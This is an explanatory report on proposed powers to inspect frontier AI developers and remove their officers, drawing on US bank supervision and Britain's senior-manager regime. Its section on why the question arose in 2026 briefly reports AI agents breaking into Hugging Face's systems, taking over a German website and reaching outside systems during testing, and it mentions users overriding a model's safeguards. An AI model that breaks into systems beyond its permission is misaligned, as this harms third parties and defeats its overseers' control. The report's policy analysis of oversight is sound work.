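# Regulatory powers to inspect frontier AI developers and remove their officers

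## The powers in question and the companies they would reach

Governments that regulate risky industries usually let some official look inside the firms, and often let the same official order changes there. In banking and a few other industries the official can also act against the people in charge. Artificial intelligence has only lately come within reach of such powers. The companies concerned are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known in the West. The people concerned are their officers, such as a chief executive or a head of security. (A director, strictly, sits on the board, and one person may be both.)

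### A ladder of powers

The powers a regulator might hold over such a company form a rough ladder, with the mildest at the bottom.

1. Request information. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had power to ask developers for information and for access to their models, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report.
2. Enter and inspect. In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, as Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes.
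3. Compel testimony. The US Federal Trade Commission can require people to answer questions under oath, and it is reportedly investigating OpenAI, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*
4. Order a change. Bank supervisors can make a bank alter its practices when they see a worrying pattern; the example comes from Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*.
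5. Halt a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals from its model Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled access to the most powerful version, as Mondaq's *License To Model* recounts.
6. Suspend an officer. An American bank regulator can order a banker out of his bank while the case against him is still pending.
7. Ban an officer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before Congress, would bar individual employees from the industry for ten years, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

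A government need not use these powers in order of severity. The Commerce Department acted within days of Fable 5's release, citing reports that users could override the model's safeguards, and Mondaq's account mentions no inspection of Anthropic.

Inspection means looking inside a company, on its premises or in its systems, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. An investigation starts from a suspected breach and uses compulsory demands for documents and testimony. Supervision is a continuing relationship, which Wills defines by wide powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. A bank's supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview staff at every level and look at new products before they reach the market. If they have concerns, they may offer informal advice, require a change, delay a launch or begin formal enforcement.

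Wills proposes that the legislature forbid certain AI activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start by spreading good safety practice from one developer to another. They would delay releases or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence only if serious risks appeared. He concedes that discretion can become arbitrary, that officials may be lenient with firms able to pay them far more than the state does, and that a regulator holding many company secrets will attract hackers. He thinks none of these objections is fatal. The hacking risk seems more serious for AI than for banking, since a thief who steals a developer's technical secrets may be able to build the product.

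The law has two main instruments against individuals. A removal order takes a person out of a post at a particular company, while a prohibition order bars them from a whole industry or from a type of role in it. A chief executive under a removal order could in principle join a rival laboratory the next week. A prohibition order would prevent that and, because the industry has so few firms, leave them almost nowhere else to work.

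No AI law or bill found by the end of November 2026 lets a regulator remove a named officer from a particular developer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes nearest because it includes ten-year bans. Wilkins does not say whether an official or a court would impose them. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill also provides for prison terms of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers who recklessly break the law. A criminal court would impose those terms, rather than a regulator.

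### Orders from agencies and orders from courts

An agency or minister makes an administrative order on its own authority. A court order comes from a judge, who hears the agency's evidence first and may refuse. Two American proposals for halting AI development differ on exactly this. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) summarises it. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated among lawmakers, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and only the judge could order the suspension, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

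Courts can also examine whether an administrative order was lawful, through judicial review, but usually only after the order has taken effect. How much this protects a company depends on how long the order lasts. According to The News International, Anthropic lost the use of two models on 12 June 2026, and the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June. A court that took a month to decide a challenge would have ruled after the restrictions had ended.

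Review beforehand guards against a mistaken halt but delays action when the danger is real. The delay may be short, since a judge can grant a temporary order within hours if the agency has its evidence ready. Review afterwards is also weak when officials have not written down their reasons, because a court cannot easily test them. The Cato Institute complains that the US executive branch can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without publishing its reasoning.

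The same choice arises with officers. An interim suspension takes an officer out of post at once, before the full hearing. If the charge later fails, the officer may get the post back, but someone else will have been running the company in the meantime.

### Which companies count

Legislators identify frontier developers by their computing power, revenue or spending rather than by name.

The best-known computing threshold is 10^26 operations, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. California's SB 1047 used this figure, and a later amendment added that the computing must have cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, recounts the bill's history and offers a spending test instead of a computing threshold. Its sample clause covers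 anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A third test is revenue. Lawfare reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both tie duties to annual revenue of $500 million or more, but that start-ups dispute whether the exemption for smaller companies spares them.

A law can also combine these tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill of July 2026, uses both the cost of computing and the revenue from the system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). All these tests target much the same small group, which Ball and Ramakrishnan put at five to ten firms in the United States.

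### Regulating the model or regulating the company

Computing power is a property of a model, while revenue and spending are properties of a company, so choosing between them is partly a choice about what the law governs. Model-based regulation attaches duties to a system that crosses some threshold, such as testing it, reporting on it or holding it back. Company-based regulation, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call entity-based, attaches duties to the developer and covers how it conducts its whole business. Use-based regulation governs what people do with AI, but it places its main burden on users, who can do little about a flaw that arose in training.

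The case against model-based triggers starts with the weaknesses of SB 1047's computing threshold. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power when it responds. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, so a law that counted only the computing used in training would have missed it. Training computing is also hard to count. A law would have to settle whether the total includes a failed run that had to restart, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. It would also have to settle whether it covers a second, cheaper model trained on a design that a covered model discovered.

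Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against defining the trigger by danger itself, for example by applying the law to any model that shows a settled tendency to deceive. They say this would reward developers for not testing, since a company that never tested for deception would never trigger the law. That seems right, at least while most of the evidence about dangerous behaviour comes from the developers' own tests.

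They argue, more basically, that some dangers come from how a developer is run rather than from any model. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government. It may hire a saboteur because it vetted staff carelessly, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things. They compare drugs with banks. A pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does next, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They see AI developers as more like banks. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 gives the argument some support. Broadband Breakfast notes that it began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model that the company had not released. A rule that applied only on release would therefore have come too late.

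Power over officers belongs with the company-based approach, because a regulator can judge whether someone is fit to run a laboratory only if the law sets out how a laboratory ought to be run. If the law requires only that a model pass a test, a regulator has reason to hold back a model that fails, but no obvious reason to remove anybody. A ban on building certain models is a partial exception, since it can carry personal penalties for those who defy it, as in the Sanders–Casar bill. But such a penalty punishes a breach of the ban, and it would not reach an officer who ran security negligently while every model stayed within the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves do not propose removing anyone. They mention a compulsory chief risk officer who reports to the board and, at the far end of the range, oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants, without endorsing either.

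A developer might avoid company-based regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries so that none crosses the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that so few companies could be covered that the tactic would be easy to spot. They admit they have a weaker answer to the worry that dangerous abilities will spread to small developers well behind the frontier.

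OpenAI's statement of 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), calls for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* contrasts these with rules based on company size. But Lehane also wants the rules confined to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", a limit based partly on a company's resources. A law could combine the two approaches by using a model's properties to decide which developers it covers, then imposing duties that apply to everything those developers do.

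### Why the question arose in 2026

Until 2026 this debate was mostly about hypothetical accidents. That summer OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached outside systems during testing, or tried to. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a message board, and had kept the matter quiet. An outsider with the power to inspect the company might have learned of it sooner.

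By then the developers themselves were asking for oversight. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, The Decoder reported. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a standards body like Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep pace. He proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with standing access to a company much like an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt them too, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic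 CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Some critics questioned the motives behind these requests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House suspected the developers of seeking rules that would raise costs for smaller rivals. President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation. The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for regulation. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

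On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they include a government power to block unsafe models and a role for embedded evaluators. None of the five, as Common Dreams lists them, gives the government power over who runs a developer.

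### Four questions

Regimes of this kind differ in who may inspect a developer, who may remove its officers, what the regulator must prove, and when a court becomes involved.

The power to inspect and the power to act on the findings often belong to different bodies, and sometimes no body has the power to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework in which a federal evaluator must examine each frontier model before release. The evaluator cannot block the release, and if it misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. TechCentral reports that the heads of the laboratories have disagreed less about whether the federal government should regulate them than about which body should hold the authority.

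To halt a model, a regulator typically has to show that it is dangerous. To remove an officer, it may also have to show personal fault, such as dishonesty or wilful disregard of a known risk. Danger and fault can occur separately, since a model can be dangerous through nobody's fault and an officer can lie to a regulator about a model that turns out to be harmless.

A single regime may give the courts different roles for different powers. It might let officials read a developer's records without a judge's approval and halt a model, subject to later review, but require a full hearing before anyone loses the right to work in the industry.

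## How American bank regulators examine banks and remove bankers

An American bank regulator can examine a bank, order it to change, and ban the people who ran it without going to court first. Three federal agencies divide the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises state-chartered banks that are not members of the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises state-chartered banks that are members, along with the holding companies that own banks. All three get their enforcement powers from section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1818).

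### Examination

Examiners examine banks on a schedule, whether or not they suspect a problem. They examine a small bank every 12 months, or every 18 if it qualifies, according to FDIC estimates in the Federal Register (2026). In March 2026 the FDIC supervised 2,700 insured banks and expected to examine between 1,319 and 1,978 of the smaller ones each year.

Supervisors do part of their work at the bank itself. Wills notes that they can sit in on meetings and ask for more data whenever they want it, without opening an investigation. Most banks cooperate, but the agency also has compulsory powers during an ordinary examination. The statute, whose text the Federal Reserve publishes, lets it put witnesses under oath and subpoena documents and testimony anywhere in the United States. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. If someone resists a subpoena, the agency has to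 ask a federal court to enforce it.

If a bank's books are so incomplete that examiners cannot determine its financial condition, the agency can begin proceedings and immediately order the bank to restore its records. A similar power over AI developers would be important because an inspector who arrives after an incident depends on whatever logs the company kept.

Examiners then rate the bank on matters including the quality of its assets, its earnings, its liquidity and its management. If the bank receives a poor rating and does not correct the weakness, the agency may treat the weakness as an "unsafe or unsound practice", which is grounds for a formal order.

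Examiners usually handle problems by writing down what they want fixed in a "matter requiring attention", a demand they send privately to the bank. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision*, which favours tighter limits on examiners, describes these demands as nonbinding but influential. A bank that disagrees can appeal within the agency. In January 2026 the FDIC (2026) replaced its appeals committee with a separate office whose reviewers it hires from outside.

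Much of the agency's influence comes from the cease-and-desist order that may follow. To issue one, the agency serves a notice of charges and holds a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. If it finds the charges proved, it can order the bank to stop a practice and repair the damage. The order may also limit the bank's growth, make it sell assets or cancel contracts, or require it to hire qualified officers, whom the agency may insist on approving. The agency can also restrict what a particular person does at the bank, for example by taking lending decisions away from a manager without removing him.

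Such an order normally takes effect 30 days after service. The agency can issue a temporary order that binds the bank immediately if waiting for the hearing would probably let the bank become insolvent, lose significant assets or otherwise harm its depositors. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set the temporary order aside.

### The test for removing a banker

The removal power, in section 8(e), covers directors, officers, employees, controlling shareholders and some outside contractors. The agency must prove three things, which the FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, calls misconduct, effect and culpability. Each has alternatives, and the agency needs to prove only one alternative for each.

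| Part of the test | What the agency may prove |
|---|---|
| Misconduct | The person broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the agency; or took part in an unsafe or unsound practice; or breached a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty and care owed to the bank |
| Effect | The bank lost money or suffered other damage, or probably will; or the conduct harmed depositors' interests, or could have; or the person gained from it |
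| Culpability | The conduct involved personal dishonesty; or it showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness |

The agency must show that the charge is more likely true than not, which is the ordinary civil standard of proof. The effect requirement seems easy to meet, since possible harm to depositors is enough. Culpability is harder to prove. The FDIC usually does so by showing deception, concealment, fraud or theft. Without dishonesty, it must show that the banker either acted deliberately while knowing of abnormal risks, or persisted over time despite risks that were abnormal and obvious. The FDIC compares this to recklessness. A banker who makes one honest but foolish loan should therefore avoid removal.

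FDIC staff look at what a banker did and knew, because a title alone is weak evidence. They also consider whether he ignored warnings from auditors or regulators. A private demand for correction can therefore become evidence later, because an executive who received one and left the problem alone will find it harder to claim that he did not know about it.

The agency does not have to remove a banker even when every legal ground for removal is met. The FDIC (1988) let a bank president keep his job despite finding that he had made poor loans as a branch manager at another bank. It thought removal too harsh given several mitigating factors.

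Congress has changed how much fault regulators must show to remove a banker. *The Banker Removal Power* (Lin and Menand, 2022) traces the power to 1933, when Congress hoped that bankers who could lose their jobs would listen to regulators' informal advice. In 1966, Congress created the cease-and-desist order and limited removal to cases of dishonesty. It dropped that limit in 1978 after evidence of growing misconduct by executives, and broadened the power again in 1989 after hundreds of bank failures.

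The agency can remove a banker for deliberately breaking the rules on reporting cash and other monetary transactions without proving effect or culpability. It can also remove an officer who knew that a colleague was breaking those rules or laundering money, though it must consider whether the officer tried to stop it. If prosecutors charge a banker with a serious crime of dishonesty, the agency may suspend him when his presence threatens depositors or public confidence in the bank. It can still start an ordinary removal case if he is acquitted.

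### From notice to appeal

A removal case begins with a written notice that sets out the facts and schedules a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. A banker who does not appear, in person or through a lawyer, is treated as having consented to removal.

After serving the notice, the agency may suspend the banker if it decides this is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The suspension takes effect when he receives it. He has ten days to ask a federal district court for a stay. Without one, he remains suspended until the agency drops the charges or a final order takes effect. The statute sets no other time limit, so a suspension could last for years in a slow case. The FDIC's manual reserves the power for extreme situations, such as an immediate threat to a bank.

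An administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a result. These judges work in the executive branch, and at the FDIC the board of directors appoints them. The board then decides the case itself, so the agency that brought the charges also decides whether they are true. It need not accept everything the judge recommends. In a December 2024 decision about a banker's handling of a repossessed drilling rig, the FDIC (2024) departed from its judge's reasoning in some respects but still imposed a ban and a $105,000 penalty.

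The final order normally takes effect after 30 days. The banker can petition a federal court of appeals within those 30 days, but the order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. A judge can therefore intervene soon after an interim suspension or after the final decision, but the agency does not need a court's permission before taking either step.

A ban covers every insured bank, as well as credit unions, farm-credit institutions and the bank regulators. Knowingly violating it is a crime. The agency can bring a case up to six years after a banker resigns or otherwise leaves. The agency that imposed a ban can end it, or relax it to allow one job at one bank, if it and the new employer's regulator both consent in writing. The FDIC wants evidence of rehabilitation and will not reconsider a ban merely because the banker says it was wrongly imposed.

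### *Calcutt v. FDIC*

Harry Calcutt was president and chief executive of Northwestern Bank in Traverse City, Michigan, from 2000 to 2013, according to Banking Dive. Northwestern lent its largest group of borrowers another $690,000 after earlier trouble, and in January 2011 they defaulted for a third time, according to Courthouse News. The FDIC began proceedings against Calcutt in 2013, alleging that he had approved a series of unsafe transactions with the group and hidden their nature from the bank's board and its regulators.

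An administrative law judge held a hearing in 2015. Before he issued his recommendation, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that the Securities and Exchange Commission had appointed similar judges improperly. The FDIC reappointed its own judges, and a different one reheard the case in 2019 (*Calcutt v. FDIC*, 6th Cir. 2022). In April 2020 the new judge recommended a ban and a $125,000 penalty. The FDIC's board imposed both that December in its *Decision and Order to Remove and Prohibit from Further Participation* (2020). The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, suspended the order while it considered Calcutt's appeal.

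In June 2022 that court found that the FDIC had made legal errors but upheld the sanctions because it thought the evidence supported them under the correct rules. The main error was in the effect part of the test, where the FDIC had not asked whether Calcutt's conduct was the proximate cause of the bank's losses. A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to hold the person responsible.

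Calcutt went to the Supreme Court. By April 2023 the FDIC itself was asking for the case back, according to Law360's *Harry C. Calcutt, III, Petitioner v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*. On 22 May the justices reversed the Sixth Circuit in a seven-page unsigned opinion, without hearing oral argument, as Howe (2023) reported in *Justices rule on challenge to FDIC order*. They held that the choice of sanction was at the agency's discretion, and that a court could not make that choice for it by assuming the result would have been the same. They did not say that Calcutt was innocent or the ban excessive. They recognised an exception for cases in which there is no real doubt about the outcome, which the ABA Banking Journal (2023) summarises, but it did not apply to Calcutt's case.

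The FDIC took almost three more years to reach the same result. Orrick's *FDIC reaffirms prohibition order and penalty for former bank executive* (2026) sets out its April 2026 findings, which closely fit the three-part test.

The FDIC found that Calcutt had committed misconduct by approving a deal without the financial analysis or personal guarantees that the bank's lending policy required. It also found that he had given false answers on an FDIC examination questionnaire, and had arranged to sell problem loans to affiliated banks before an examination and buy them back afterwards.

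On effect, the FDIC found that Calcutt had directly and foreseeably caused a $30,000 write-off, an unjustified dividend from which he profited, and at least part of $6.443 million in loan losses. Calcutt blamed the wider economy, but the FDIC did not accept that this broke the chain of causation. On culpability, it found both personal dishonesty and wilful and continuing disregard. Two of the three acts of misconduct were attempts to defeat the examination, which are much clearer evidence of dishonesty than a badly documented loan.

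Calcutt's case is still open and has returned to the Sixth Circuit, where the *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) supports his claim to a jury trial. But the Seventh Circuit rejected a similar claim in August, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Seventh Circuit upholds FDIC’s in-house enforcement process* (2026).

It took thirteen years to settle whether Calcutt could work in banking, partly because of bad luck. But the case suggests that the ordinary removal process is too slow to deal with an urgent danger. Calcutt had stopped running Northwestern Bank years before the board's first decision, and the bank no longer exists. If an officer is putting the public at risk now, only an interim suspension is quick enough, and it is also the power that the agency can use with the least proof.

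### Who gets banned

The agencies use their power to remove bankers sparingly, though it looks formidable in the statute. Lin and Menand collected the Fed's removal cases from 1989 to 2019, some of them through freedom-of-information requests, and found an average of 7.2 a year. The FDIC's monthly lists for 2026 also show small numbers, with a single prohibition order in February (FDIC, 2026).

Most of these orders do not remove anybody. Lin and Menand found that 91% of the Fed's orders banned people who had already left banking. One went to a teller whom SunTrust Bank had dismissed for stealing $21,200. With that ban, the Fed warned other banks about the teller. It was not trying to change anything at SunTrust, and the ban had no effect there.

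Between 1989 and 1993, more than three-quarters of the Fed's domestic orders were against presidents, chief executives, chairmen and directors, but in the five years to 2019, 72% were against junior or middle-ranking staff whom their employers had already dismissed. Since the late 1990s, the most common reason for an order has been embezzlement or misuse of funds, which criminal law already covers. Lin and Menand found only three cases about poor oversight or reckless management, and two of those were against supervisors of the same rogue trader.

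The Fed removed no senior executive of a major American bank in the two decades before Lin and Menand's article. During those years the largest banks paid $195 billion in fines and penalties and admitted to fraud, bribery and money laundering. Lin and Menand connect the change to the consolidation of the industry. The legal test for removal may also help explain it. In a bank with a few dozen staff, the chief executive may approve a bad loan himself, as Calcutt did. In a bank with many thousands, the chief executive is rarely the person who breaks the rule, and it takes far more work to prove that he knew of the risk and disregarded it.

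These figures cover only the Fed, so they leave out the OCC's cases against former executives of Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Lin and Menand concede that little is known about how the OCC and the FDIC use the same power, so evidence from the Fed alone can't establish how much the statute allows.

Frontier developers fall somewhere between the two kinds of bank. They are large and rich, but a few people decide what to train and when to release it, and records of those decisions may show who knew what. That would make culpability easier to prove than at a giant bank, if the regulator could get the records.

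### A narrower definition, and Silicon Valley Bank

Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice", a term used throughout section 8. Some courts have relied on a description that John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave to Congress in 1966. He described it as any act or omission that is contrary to accepted standards of prudence and could lead to abnormal risk, loss or damage if it continued. This gave examiners broad discretion, because the harm only had to be possible.

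In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to narrow the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice, and their final rule took effect on 2 November 2026. A bank's conduct now meets the definition only if it departs from accepted standards of prudence and either has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, is likely to cause such harm or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The agencies declined to put a percentage on "likely", but say that a mere possibility is not enough.

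The OCC and FDIC also limited when examiners can privately demand corrections. Examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention" only when the bank has broken a banking law, or when imprudent conduct has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. Anything less serious becomes a "supervisory observation", which the bank need not act on or even show to its board. The Fed did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). In April the FDIC's general counsel had also asked its board to approve a joint rule removing reputation risk from supervision. *Final Rule on Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (Reed, 2026) argued that considering reputation risk made supervision more subjective.

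Supporters say examiners had come to focus on paperwork instead of dangers. One commenter told the agencies that a high share of findings concerned non-financial matters and that bank staff were spending more and more time on them. Another complained that examiners were making policy privately, one bank at a time, instead of through public rules. Opponents replied that by the time harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent, and that the new test leaves out improbable but very large dangers. They also argued that weak internal procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble, but the agencies answered that this did not match their experience. Sufranski, a lawyer writing in a personal capacity, objected that the phrase already had a settled legal meaning and that the agencies would be limiting their own powers.

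The bank failures of March 2023 can be cited both for and against a narrower definition. Silicon Valley Bank and several other large banks collapsed when customers withdrew uninsured deposits in response to serious weaknesses in the banks' finances. The OCC and the FDIC cite these failures as a reason to concentrate on material financial risk. But the old, broader definition had not stopped examiners from looking at finances, and the law already allowed a regulator to issue an immediate temporary order against a bank heading for insolvency. Since the regulators had the legal power to act, the problem was in noticing the danger or deciding to act on it. A narrower definition might help if examiners were distracted, but it would do harm if they were too slow to move from private concern to a formal order, because it makes them wait for stronger evidence.

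The rule exempts cases against individuals, including officers, which remain under the old standards. The first draft covered individuals as well as banks, but commenters pointed out that one person's misconduct will rarely damage the overall finances of a very large bank. A careless lender at such a bank might therefore escape any sanction, move to a small one and do the same again. The agencies agreed and added the exemption. A practice too minor to justify an order against a big bank could therefore still count as misconduct by the person responsible, although the agency would also have to prove effect and culpability.

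Choosing the threshold would be even harder for AI. The most feared accidents from frontier models are thought to be unlikely in any one year but enormous if they happen. If supervisors could demand changes only when serious harm was likely, they could do little about these accidents, but if any possible harm were enough, they could demand almost anything.

### Supervising AI developers like banks

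In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends bank-style supervision only where three conditions hold: supervision can achieve the aim, no other kind of regulation can, and the aim matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion. He believes frontier AI meets all three. Fixed rules would quickly become outdated, and many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so he wants officials to watch closely and keep strict rules in reserve.

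His strongest argument is that supervisors inside a developer could learn of new capabilities before the company announced them and see how it was using its own models internally. A test at release would miss both. In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Bennett builds on Wills and adds that periodic inspections and standard reports cannot keep up with such a fast-moving industry. He wants officials to follow one company continuously and come to know it well, and he finds finance a more useful model than nuclear power. By that standard, examinations every 12 or 18 months, as at banks, would be much too infrequent.

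Bennett worries most about capture, the leniency towards industry that Wills blames partly on the gap in pay. Wills replies that government can offer able people a chance to serve the public and make decisions that matter. This may help with recruitment, but it does little to prevent leniency from an official who hopes to work for the developer next year. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a proposal for an industry-funded regulator under government supervision, would solve the pay problem by having the industry cover market salaries. But it would also give developers seats on the board, so it may not make capture less likely. The proposal argues that companies already lobby in private, and that a formal body would at least make their influence visible.

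On arbitrary discretion, Wills says that flexibility allows a mild response to a mild problem and gives companies a reason to be frank, since openness can earn them lighter treatment. He relies on careful design and good staff to prevent abuse. The experience of banking is less reassuring than he suggests, because after decades of broad discretion, two of the three federal bank regulators decided that their examiners needed tighter limits. Those limits may now stop examiners from acting early. Wills also worries that supervisors will gradually take on more than they should, and would limit them to the developers of the most capable systems and the most serious risks. The complaints about bank examiners and paperwork suggest this worry is reasonable.

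His answer on security is the least detailed, because he calls for strong protection against leaks and hackers but does not say what it would be. Inspectors could partly reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's own machines and taking no copies. But they would then depend on the company's systems, and it would be harder to check later what they had seen.

All the sanctions Wills proposes fall on the company. Lin and Menand argue that in banking this is not enough, because shareholders often profit from the risks that supervisors want to reduce, and written rules never cover every dangerous choice. They think senior managers will take informal warnings seriously only if they face a believable threat of losing their jobs. Their own data weaken this argument somewhat. The Fed removed no senior executive of a major bank in two decades but kept supervising those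 banks, so informal warnings must have some effect without the threat. However, the banks' record of lawbreaking in those years gives little sign that the warnings worked well enough.

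## How British financial regulators hold named managers responsible

After a failure at a large bank, it can be very hard to show which executive was responsible. British regulators therefore require each bank to state in writing, in advance, which executive is responsible for what. Their system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, began in March 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was still low after the financial crisis. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run it together. The FCA oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the PRA oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. Both regulate large banks.

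Under the regime, a regulator must approve a firm's senior managers. Each year, the firm itself must check other staff whose jobs could let them do significant harm, and give a certificate to each one who is fit for the job. Most employees must follow conduct rules on matters such as integrity and openness, and senior managers must follow additional rules.

### Approval, responsibilities and reasonable steps

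A firm needs approval before a senior manager takes up the post, as HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains. The regulators consider the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness, and have three months to decide. In the latest quarterly figures from the FCA (2026), it decided 99.7% of its applications in time and the PRA decided all of its own in time. The figures don't show how many candidates the regulators turned down.

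Each senior manager also has a statement of responsibilities, a document listing what they are in charge of. The FCA Handbook requires the firm to send the regulator a new version after any significant change. An investigator can therefore look up who was responsible for an area instead of working it out from an organisation chart. Some proposals for AI laboratories would likewise make a named person responsible for each major decision.

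Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulators' rules. When something fails, the regulator can hold them liable only if it shows that they did less than a reasonable person in the same job would have done. They must also tell the regulators, unprompted, anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. An officer with a similar duty at OpenAI would probably have had to report that the company's agents had taken over a German website.

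### Reports by outside experts

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the main British statute on financial regulation, lets a regulator obtain a report on a firm from an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The regulator does not need to suspect a breach, and it decides what the report must cover. It can appoint the expert directly or make the firm hire one that the regulator has nominated or approved. The firm pays in either case.

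This could help with AI, where British officials may gain the power to inspect a company but lack people who understand what they find. It also avoids part of the pay problem that worries Wills and Bennett, since the developer would pay the expert's market fee. But an expert who hopes for later work from the same company has a reason to be lenient, and direct appointment by the regulator only partly removes it. With so few frontier developers, experts with no ties to any of them may be scarce.

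### TSB's failed computer migration

Over one weekend in April 2018, TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its computer systems off a platform owned by Lloyds, its former parent. SABIS, a pair of companies owned by TSB's new Spanish parent, Sabadell, had built the replacement. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed and all 550 branches had trouble. The failures affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer.

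The PRA could tell from existing documents that Abarca had been in charge of the migration. His statement of responsibilities gave him the job of designing and managing it, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would make its systems unstable. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS. Before joining TSB he had run SABIS's Spanish company, so he was overseeing his former business.

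The case depended on how thoroughly Abarca had checked that SABIS was ready. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and by October 2017 TSB's risk staff were warning the board that the bank could not see all the risks this created. TSB had moved a few services early and they had developed faults, but Abarca did not make sure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident of being ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one critical subcontractor had not yet given its confirmation. The PRA found that the letter's assurances were partly expectations about the future, not facts about completed work. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. He told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. The board received a 972-page memorandum on the migration but not the letter. TSB had practically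 no way to reverse the migration once it was complete.

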